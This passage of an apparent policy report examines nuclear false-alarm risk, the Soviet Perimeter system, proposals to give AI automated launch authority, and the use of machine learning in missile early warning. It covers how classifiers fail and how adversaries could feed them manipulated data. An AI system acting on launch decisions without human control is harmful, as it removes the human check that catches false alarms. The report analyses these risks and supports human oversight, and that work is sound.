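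The weakest input, as Barrett and colleagues concede, is the chance that a leader would launch after a serious false alarm, because no leader has ever done so. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjusted for past cases. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). They knew of only one case in which a leader had considered launching, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, which gives a probability of one in three. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. If he is right, there are no cases, and the method gives one in two. Evidence that the 1995 incident was less dangerous would therefore wrongly raise the estimated risk of war.

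They also checked their result against the absence of war. If the annual risk were above about 8 percent, 37 years without a launch on false warning would have been less than 5 percent likely. This check rules out very little, because even at 2 percent a year there would be a 47 percent chance of no such launch in 37 years.

Two broader estimates, which include wars that start without a false alarm, are of similar size. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the chance that nuclear deterrence fails at roughly 1 percent a year. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years above 50 percent, which works out to just over 1 percent a year. The agreement between Hellman and Barrett's group is weak evidence, because Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman's earlier work.

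Other experts have declined to give a number. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 ways a war could begin but does not estimate their total probability. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) does not assess the size of the risk either. This was reasonable, given how much the published figures depend on guesses about leaders. The calculations are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for estimating the risk. Independence between sensors and the time available both matter a great deal.

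### Near misses as evidence of safety or luck

Every false alarm so far has ended without a launch. Scott Sagan, cited by Ford, calls the difficulty of interpreting this record "the catch 22 of close calls". The incidents might show that the safeguards catch errors as designed, or that the world has been lucky and the luck will eventually run out.

The annual risk of a launch on false warning is the number of serious alarms a year multiplied by the chance that each leads to a launch. Two alarms a year with a 1 in 200 chance each give a risk of 1 percent, and so does one alarm every 50 years with a 1 in 2 chance. A long period without nuclear war limits the plausible annual risk, but it doesn't separately limit the number of alarms or the chance that each leads to a launch. A long list of survived alarms can therefore support the view that the risk is high, because there were many opportunities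 for disaster, or that it is low, because the safeguards worked each time.

The argument therefore depends on how close each alarm came to a launch. Chatham House thinks the world has been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have several times prevented the use of nuclear weapons. Tertrais (2017) disagreed in *“On the brink”—really?*, after examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that even the worst incidents did not come very close to nuclear use. Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

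Hellman compares each year without war to a coin toss that lands on tails. Some coins fall flat at once and others wobble on their edge before landing on tails, but the wobble suggests that heads was possible. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began when a tyre failure ruptured a tank, so engineers who had studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger.

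This is a good reason to study near misses, but it is hard to estimate a risk from them. Engineers could have used other aircraft to estimate how often a fuel leak causes a fire and a fire causes a crash. There is no such record of presidents deciding whether to launch. Hellman suggests using wargames and failures of conventional deterrence instead, and he sometimes bases an estimate on how many of the officers involved thought a risk worth taking. In 1999 an American general gave an order that risked combat with Russian troops in Kosovo, and a British general refused to carry it out. One of the two thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman's first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed is 50 percent. By the usual statistical methods, one out of two is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

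The list of known close calls is also biased and too short because of secrecy, as Bennett notes. Bennett argues that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on nuclear risks. It would set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but not on the chance of war, because each hidden alarm that ended safely is also another case in which the safeguards worked.

Only a world without nuclear war can count its near misses in this way. If 1,000 worlds had a 0.02 percent annual risk of nuclear war and another 1,000 had a 2 percent risk, about 993 of the safer worlds and 474 of the more dangerous ones would still be at peace after 37 years. Historians in all of these would find that every alarm had ended without a launch. If a war left no historians, no historian would find a launch, however high the risk. The peaceful record may still be weak evidence of safety, since about two-thirds of the peaceful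 worlds are safer ones. But that inference treats our world as a random draw from the peaceful worlds, which is open to dispute. A real nuclear war would also probably leave some historians, which makes this selection problem less severe.

How close each alarm came to causing a launch is better evidence, because historians should find more alarms that stopped one step short if the world has been dangerous but lucky. Tertrais has the stronger case on the technical alarms by that measure. Officers in 1979 and 1980 rejected the false data within minutes, and in 1983 several steps still separated Petrov's report from a launch. But none of those alarms came during an open confrontation between the superpowers. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. If he is even roughly right, alarms in calmer times are a poor guide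 to how one would end during such a crisis.

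## Perimeter and the proposals to automate retaliation

Leaders who expect an attack to kill them or cut their communications have a reason to launch on weak evidence, because their surviving missiles might never receive an order. In the 1970s Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, to send that order after the leaders were dead. Valery Yarynich, a retired missile forces colonel and Podvig's source on the system, argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait. Two American writers have proposed an automated system for the United States, but theirs could launch before any warhead had landed.

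### From activation to launch

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article for which Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed key details.

Perimeter does nothing until the leadership switches it on. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it lets the station order a launch without further instructions. Podvig writes that the preliminary command authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. Blair and Podvig are probably describing the same step.

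One condition is that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. According to *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect explosions. The reserve post must also have lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. If the line still works, surviving officials can decide for themselves. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' wiki page and a weak source for such a precise detail, says that in that case Perimeter would shut down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack.

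If the line is dead, the decision passes to a small crew in a protected bunker. A buried antenna transmits the launch order to sites up to 600 miles away, where command rockets carrying radio transmitters take off automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets pass over the missile fields and broadcast the order to the missiles, which launch without any action by their local crews.

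On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a test of the command rockets that at first looked like an ordinary exercise. Two Soviet missiles took off 40 minutes apart. Blair explains that the first was a command rocket, which relayed the launch order to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. Because of this test, the command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter, while the sensors and the bunker are known mainly from interviews.

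### The crew in the bunker

Blair wrote that the crew only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an official who receives the authority to launch, which suggests that the official has a real choice. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew would have.

Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed switching the system to a fully automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the enemy that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. The documents are better evidence than Blair's interviews of what Soviet leaders allowed the equipment to do, though the interviews are good evidence of its capabilities.

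Perimeter therefore probably had a human crew in the loop, but a badly informed one. The crew would know that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow did not answer, but they might have no way of learning who had attacked or whether a ceasefire was already under discussion.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a report that Perimeter came online in 1985. If so, Soviet leaders did not yet have it during the alarm of September 1983. Its status today is less clear. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said in an interview shortly before August 2019 that it was working and had been improved. He was in a position to know, but Russia benefits if its enemies believe him. His remark doesn't establish what the crew would have to do, or whether Russia has changed the conditions for a launch.

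### How guaranteed retaliation could buy time

Thompson's *Wired* article (2009) sets out Yarynich's argument. If radar picked up an ambiguous signal, Soviet leaders could turn on Perimeter and wait. If the signal turned out to be geese, they could turn it off again. Nuclear explosions at home are much easier to confirm than distant launches, so waiting would give leaders better evidence. Yarynich said the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson also quotes, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads" (reproduced in WarfareSims, *Perimeter, again*).

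The formula for how sure a leader must be before launching supports this reasoning. In the earlier example, the leaders of a country whose only missiles were in silos had a threshold of 80 percent. If Perimeter reduces the loss from waiting to a twentieth, the threshold rises to almost 99 percent. A confirmed alarm in a crisis, which was 82 percent likely to be real, would then no longer justify launching.

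But the leader has to trust the system. If it has only an even chance of working, the threshold in this example is about 88 percent. Some missiles must also survive, because Perimeter protects the launch order but not the silos. The Soviet Union prepared for this by hardening its forces so that a missile could still launch after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

Perimeter's secrecy supports Yarynich's account. A system meant to deter the Americans from killing the Soviet leadership would work only if they knew about it, whereas one meant to calm Soviet leaders could work in secret. But Soviet officials kept most things secret, so this is modest evidence. No leader is known to have waited because of Perimeter, either. By Podvig's account, Soviet procedure already called for waiting until warheads exploded. Perimeter made that policy less risky for the leaders who followed it, which is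 a weaker claim than Yarynich's.

### Mistakes that Perimeter removes and adds

A leader who relied on Perimeter would not have to act on false alarms like those caused by sunlight reflected from clouds or a Norwegian research rocket, since neither causes a nuclear explosion. But Perimeter can also give false signals. RAND, an American research institute, counts a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war, along with a false early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

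The sensors could register a natural event or an accident as an attack. A large meteor exploding in the air would shake the ground and raise the air pressure but emit no nuclear radiation, so a system that required all three signals should reject it. A real nuclear explosion is harder to handle, because it might be an accident with one of the country's own weapons or a single enemy missile launched by mistake. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after one explosion for that reason. If Perimeter had taken over, those leaders would be dead or out of reach and could not make that choice.

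A loss of communication is also ambiguous. Sabotage, a power failure or a cyber attack could cut off a command post whose officers were still alive, and in a conventional war an enemy might bomb its communications for ordinary military reasons.

Requiring both an explosion and a broken link gives a lot of protection if the two errors are unrelated. To use invented rates, suppose the sensors falsely report an explosion once in ten years, the link fails once a year, and each error lasts an hour. If the errors are independent, they will overlap about once in 44,000 years. But if one false report in a hundred comes from an event that also cuts the link, such as a huge accidental explosion near the command post, they will coincide about once in 1,000 years. Common-cause failure therefore matters here for the same reason it does with satellites and radar.

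Keeping Perimeter switched off in peacetime greatly reduces these risks. But leaders would then switch it on in a crisis, when bombing, jamming and sabotage are most likely to break the links. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

A crew could catch some of these errors by trying another line or listening for ordinary radio broadcasts, but only if it had real discretion and was not just carrying out mechanical procedures.

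### The American "dead hand" proposal

According to Blair, US presidents from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s prepared for the loss of the national leadership by authorizing military commanders to order nuclear retaliation. Commanders could do so if they lost contact with the leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were close to Perimeter's, but people judged whether they had been met. Blair presumed in 1993 that the arrangement still existed.

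Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new weapons were shrinking the time for a decision so much that people might be unable to act. They pointed to stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic cruise missiles that might arrive six minutes after launch. They considered three responses: the United States could build forces better able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an imminent attack, or place its own fast weapons near its adversaries to push them into arms control.

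Their fourth option was a command system run by artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI often fails and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars. They also wrote that they cared more about getting the United States to address the shortage of time than about which option it chose.

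About five years later they gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorize that response itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary. To guard against mistakes, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before passing on an assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

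Despite its name, this proposal lacks the feature Yarynich's argument depends on. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. The American system in automatic mode could respond while the missiles were still in the air and the president was alive. It would provide no extra time to question a warning, and amounts to automated launch on warning. The article describes Perimeter as launching when contact with the leadership is lost but doesn't mention the explosions, which makes the two systems look more alike than they are.

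Matt Field, a journalist at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised the original idea as giving AI "control over the launch button" (*Strangelove redux*, 2019). Lowther and McGiffin reply that their system would not give AI authority to decide, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance. But the president would have chosen only how to respond to an attack. Software would decide whether an attack was happening, and machines got that wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Using several algorithms would not necessarily help, because they could all mistake the same sunlight for a rocket plume.

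The peacetime conference is the best part of the plan. A choice made over several days with time for argument should be better than an unrehearsed one made in seven minutes. A president could hold the conference without building the automatic mode. Even in manual mode, the screen would show a strike that the president had already approved, perhaps years earlier and in different circumstances. The screen would also need to show the option to wait.

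### Luke O'Brien's reply

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that Russia's new weapons had changed much. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but this had been true for decades. He thought Russia wanted the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

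He is convincing about Avangard and Poseidon, but on cruise missiles he shows only that the danger is old, not that it is small. Still, an undetected missile would not trigger an automatic system either, because faster software helps only after sensors detect something.

O'Brien also objected that such a system could not count on good data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, and he pointed out that a Go player can always see where the stones are. Before a war, an adversary would try to feed false information to American sensors, and during one it would attack the sensors and the links between them. Software cautious enough to ignore gaps and contradictions might respond no sooner than people would, so automation does not remove the familiar trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

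He preferred cheaper ways to keep leaders alive and in touch with their forces, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggested a "Letter of Last Resort", written instructions that a submarine commander would open if the government had been destroyed. Like Perimeter, the letter would let a leader wait, knowing that retaliation was still possible. But American crews normally receive the codes that unlock their weapons with the launch order, so they would need some way to launch without that order, which would make an unauthorized launch easier.

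### Whether automated threats are more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a country invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war if anyone interferes. Such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. Fear of the consequences would not stop a computer, so a leader can make the threat more believable by handing it the decision, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he cannot swerve.

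They tested the idea on the British public and on members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, chosen at random, while the members of Parliament read both in random order.

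| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower if automated | No significant difference | 9 points lower if automated |
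| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

The second public survey used milder wording, without the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. This change may explain why the effect on support for defying him was less certain. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported defying the threat.

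The results for politicians matter most, and they fit the theory badly. In theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the politicians backed down slightly more often without finding the threat more believable or an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they could more easily justify retreat to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the survey tested neither. The nine-percentage-point difference also represents only ten or eleven of the 117 politicians, and reading both versions may have encouraged them to answer differently.

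In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that governments should take the danger seriously even though the effects are modest. A state that fears losing its leadership, or is losing a conventional war, might see automation as a way to protect itself or blackmail others. Schwartz and Horowitz firmly oppose building an automated launch system. They recommend stronger retaliatory forces, a treaty against automated launch, threats of economic sanctions against states that build such systems, and NATO wargames to plan a response.

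They concede that a state would struggle to prove its system was real, because it would not share the software with an enemy and could gain by bluffing. They think their results suggest that even a reasonable suspicion might make an opponent back down. The surveys didn't test this, because every participant who read about the automated system also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on.

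The imagined system is also far more dangerous than Perimeter. It could launch without a nuclear explosion or a loss of contact with Putin, so a false radar track could be enough to start a nuclear war.

### Human departures from procedure

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues the opposite in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, spring 2026). According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he argues that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable. He says deterrence needs time, communication and a chance to reconsider, and that people have prevented disasters by using common sense instead of following instructions. His examples include the radar echoes from the Moon in 1960, which the warning system rated as an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and Petrov in 1983.

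The history makes a better case for human judgement than for disobedience. Petrov did his job by reporting the alarm as false, although Orlando writes that he did nothing, and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 mostly followed their procedures. Departures from procedure can also cause false alarms, as happened in 1978 when a Soviet radar commander ran a simulation for a visitor.

Orlando's stronger argument is that software handles unfamiliar situations poorly. Engineers can write rules for the errors they foresee, but nobody had foreseen that the Moon would look like a missile attack. A person can at least notice that something is odd and ask another question. Orlando grants that an automatic response might deter an attacker, who could not count on hesitation, but he concludes that automating the decision would expose everyone to catastrophe without making nuclear powers more secure.

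### Why Russia might want such a system more

The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Geography partly supports this view. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars far forward to give its leaders extra minutes of warning. O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that accurate conventional missiles, combined with missile defences, could let the United States strike first and survive Russian retaliation. American leaders have more warning and can rely on their submarines.

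Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. If so, an American effort to threaten Russia's leaders or its surviving missiles would make a dangerous Russian system more likely. Russia, unlike the United States, has not publicly pledged to keep humans in control.

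Russia's reasons for fearing the loss of its leaders are a stronger argument for a command post that can outlive them than for removing its crew. A crew in a deep bunker needs only minutes to read its instruments and send an order, and once the warheads have landed, it has time to check whether anyone in Moscow is still alive before launching the command rockets. Soviet leaders had the option of a fully automatic system during one of the tensest decades of the Cold War but chose to keep the crew.

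## AI in early warning and the rules on human control

There is no public evidence that any nuclear state lets a computer launch its weapons alone, but armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to the earlier step in which officers judge whether a warning is real. Software that rejects false missile tracks or compares satellite data with radar could give a president better evidence within the same seven minutes. A mistake in that software could also mislead every officer who might otherwise have caught it. Most of the rules on human control concern the decision to launch, and few deal clearly with the warning that comes before it.

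### In use, in development and proposed

Early-warning systems already use what *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) calls rule-based AI. Programmers write the conditions a signal must meet to count as a missile, and the program sends its result to officers to check. Newer software uses machine learning to work out the conditions itself from examples that people have labelled, such as recordings of missile launches and forest fires. A learned classifier is a program of this kind that sorts signals into categories.

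NORAD uses a system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors into one picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster, but faster assessments are not necessarily more accurate.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Agahi describes two other possible uses of AI. It could find unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor, and it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. American satellites were already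 comparing signatures in 1980, so only the method would be new. A learned classifier might detect differences that engineers never thought to write into a rule.

The most recent plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. Its call for bids, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The software should issue "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts to review or for automated systems to use. The call does not mention nuclear command, where saving a few seconds would make very little difference to a president with seven minutes to decide. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*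 (2026) relates the project to missile defence, where seconds matter a great deal because crews must quickly decide which targets to use scarce, expensive interceptors on.

| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules for detecting launches and tracking missiles | In use |
| Pathfinder, which combines sensor data for NORAD | In use |
| Cyber defence of NC3 | Under way, with few public details |
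| Northrop Grumman's software to reject false tracks | In development in 2024 |
| The Defense Innovation Unit's threat software | Call for bids closed in September 2026 |
| Learned comparison of infrared signatures and detection of faulty sensors | Suggested by researchers |

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write about military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. They gave cyber defence of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as an example of nuclear work still going ahead. Software can search code for weaknesses or look for unusual network traffic without having to judge whether missiles are coming. But if it could disconnect a suspicious link by itself, a mistake might cut off a command post during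 a crisis.

Other evidence suggests that more AI work is under way on the nuclear side. In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He was referring to analysing large streams of data, which could include much work unrelated to missile warning. His remark is therefore compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgement, which was about the Pentagon's priorities and did not imply that nuclear work had stopped.

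The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a different concern, about AI that predicts a launch before it happens. Military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for action against missiles still on the ground. A prediction might give leaders hours instead of minutes, but they could not use the two-sensor rule to check it, because before a launch there is no plume for a satellite to detect and no missile in flight for a radar to track. An officer would have only indirect signs, such as vehicles leaving a base, which could equally be the start of an exercise. If leaders attacked the missiles because of the prediction, they would never learn whether it had been right.

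### What better software could add

Suppose new software examines every satellite alarm and rejects nine out of ten false ones, but also rejects one real attack in a hundred. In the earlier example, with two serious false alarms a year and one attack every 1,000 years, the chance that an alarm the software accepts is real would be about 0.5 percent in ordinary times, up from 0.05 percent without the software. In a crisis that made an attack 100 times more likely, the chance would rise from 4.7 to about 33 percent. If radar then confirmed the alarm, the chance would be about 98 percent, compared with 82 percent without the software.

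That would be a large improvement from one program, but only if the software performs that well and its mistakes are unrelated to the radar's. The system would also miss one more attack in every hundred. For a country with submarines at sea, the improvement is probably worth that added risk.

Combining sources should help in a similar way. An analyst with ten minutes might compare four or five feeds, while software could compare 300 and point out the one that disagrees. Unlike saving time on the telephone, this would give the president more evidence by the same deadline. Agahi adds that analysts may struggle to get through the growing volume of data during a crisis.

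Detecting faulty sensors may be the most useful of these applications. Aboard the *Gettysburg*, a new shift did not know that the ship's IFF system had failed, so the operators took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. A program that detected the absence of replies from any aircraft could have warned them. According to Blair, NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Software that traced the loss to an ordinary breakdown would remove one cause of mistaken high-confidence reports.

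Catching some of these faults does not require AI. NORAD dealt with the altered messages of June 1980 by adding a simple arithmetic check, which engineers could test completely. Machine learning is more useful for faults that nobody can describe in advance.

Fewer false alarms could also leave officers less practiced, because they get much of their practice from the possible threats they assess every few days. If software removes nearly all of these, officers will have less experience to draw on when they assess the remaining alarms, which will be the hardest. Commanders could compensate by inserting false warnings into training, provided they keep the training data well away from the live display.

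### How a learned classifier fails

When a system with fixed rules fails, engineers can usually find the fault. In 1960 the Greenland radar's computer probably mistook the Moon for missiles because it had no rule for late echoes, and engineers could add one. In a learned classifier, the conditions are spread across thousands or millions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "ignore late echoes". Engineers can retrain the classifier on data that includes echoes from the Moon, but they must then check whether retraining has changed its answers for other signals.

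Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They also describe deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Determinism alone offers little protection, because most trained classifiers can be deterministic too, yet engineers still cannot easily predict how one will respond to a new input.

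Examples are especially scarce in nuclear warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. Engineers have recordings of missile tests and space launches, and can simulate attacks. But a test launch involves one or a few missiles from a known range, while a massive attack might involve hundreds of missiles, jamming and damaged sensors.

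Simulation cannot fill this gap completely. If a classifier correctly identified 300 simulated attacks in a row, its true miss rate could still, by ordinary statistical standards, be as high as about 1 percent. That limit would apply only to attacks that resembled the simulated ones. If the people who built the simulation left something out, the classifier would probably never learn it, and the test would not reveal the omission.

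Serious false alarms are rare, and their causes seldom repeat. The known ones came from radar echoes off the Moon, exercise data, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. A classifier trained on the first three would have had no example of the fourth. Petrov, the officer on duty for the fourth, had no example either, but he could notice that the reliability rating was higher than the conditions should have allowed. Engineers can build a classifier that flags unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a category. This is worth doing, although a new kind of false alarm may resemble the training data too closely to be flagged.

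Another problem is that nobody can check whether the classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated for nuclear missile attacks, since none has happened. If scores are well calibrated, nine in ten alerts with a score of 90 percent turn out to be real. Weather forecasters can check this for their own scores by comparing them with the weather that followed.

A classifier's score can also mislead because it depends on the mix of examples used in training. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, and it gives a satellite alarm a score of 95 percent. At best, this means the data are 19 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm. In the earlier example, the alarm would then have about a 0.9 percent chance of being real in ordinary periods and a 48 percent chance in a crisis. A president who heard "95 percent" would very probably misunderstand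 it. A better display would show how many times more likely the data are in an attack than in a false alarm, and leave officers to combine this with how likely an attack was beforehand.

The Defense Innovation Unit asks bidders to provide "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together, even when the data are degraded. This is risky because poor data should normally lower confidence. To its credit, the unit also requires software that explains its reasoning, records where each piece of data came from and comes with documentation for government testers. But it wants models of weapons to update continuously and favours bidders who can automatically retrain and deploy their software, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the version in use.

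An adversary can exploit all these weaknesses. Researchers have often fooled image classifiers with small changes that a person would barely notice, and AI Frontiers says protecting AI from manipulated data has historically been very difficult. It also reports that the Chinese military has held wargames on distorting the information an opponent's AI receives. A country planning an attack would usually want to hide its missiles rather than fake a launch, since a fake attack could bring real retaliation. But it might create small false alarms for weeks beforehand so that officers learned to ignore them. A country that wanted two others to fight would have a motive to fake an attack.

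Officers can also be deceived. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* summarises a speech in which Admiral Richard Correll warned about forged media and influence campaigns meant to change what decision-makers believe. The article also describes how Ukraine used public statements and visible troop movements in 2022 to make Russia defend the wrong place.

Officers at four command posts have different experience, so they may not all make the same mistake at once, as four copies of one classifier would. Combining sensor data can increase the risk of a shared mistake. If a single combined picture replaced direct sensor feeds like those that exposed the false attack of 1979, officers would have nothing to compare it with. Software that combines data should therefore supplement the separate displays, even though commanders will be tempted to remove those displays to save money.

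### The rules and their legal force

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call China's agreement "a valuable first step" and say much work remains. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

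The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it provides for no inspections or penalties. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not limit the software that warns leaders an attack has begun. AI Frontiers fairly describes it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to launch, which shows how narrow the promise is.

American law is only slightly firmer. Congress included a section on AI and nuclear deterrence in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The text appears in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and improve planning. It then states that, as a matter of American policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of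 "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

Those words protect the steps that follow the president's decision, such as a launch crew turning its keys. They set no rule for who must judge the warning, or how. The section also has no penalty and does not forbid spending on a system that breaks the policy. A spending ban would have more force, and members of Congress proposed one in 2023.

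STRATCOM's own policy is broader. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner reproduce, it promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" ought to cover missile warning. But a later administration could change the policy, and it does not define what that person must be able to see or do.

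In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear states to keep such systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the states that voted for it have no legal duty to follow it.

| Rule | What it covers | Legal force |
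|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute, without enforcement |
| STRATCOM policy, 2025 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Executive policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation |

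In 2026 Congress considered wider rules on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved such rules in July. In October, when the two chambers still had to agree on a text, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

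The Pentagon may also revise directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples included space-based interceptors that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The directive covers functions in weapon systems, so a revision might have little effect on software that only shows people what the sensors have detected.

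### Approval without the means to check

Suppose a combined warning system reports a massive attack and gives it a score of 97 percent. NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon all use the system, so all three agree. The officer on duty cannot work out why the score is so high, but has no contrary evidence and approves the report at minute four. The president hears the assessment, chooses a strike plan at minute sixteen and gives the order a minute later, and launch crews turn their keys.

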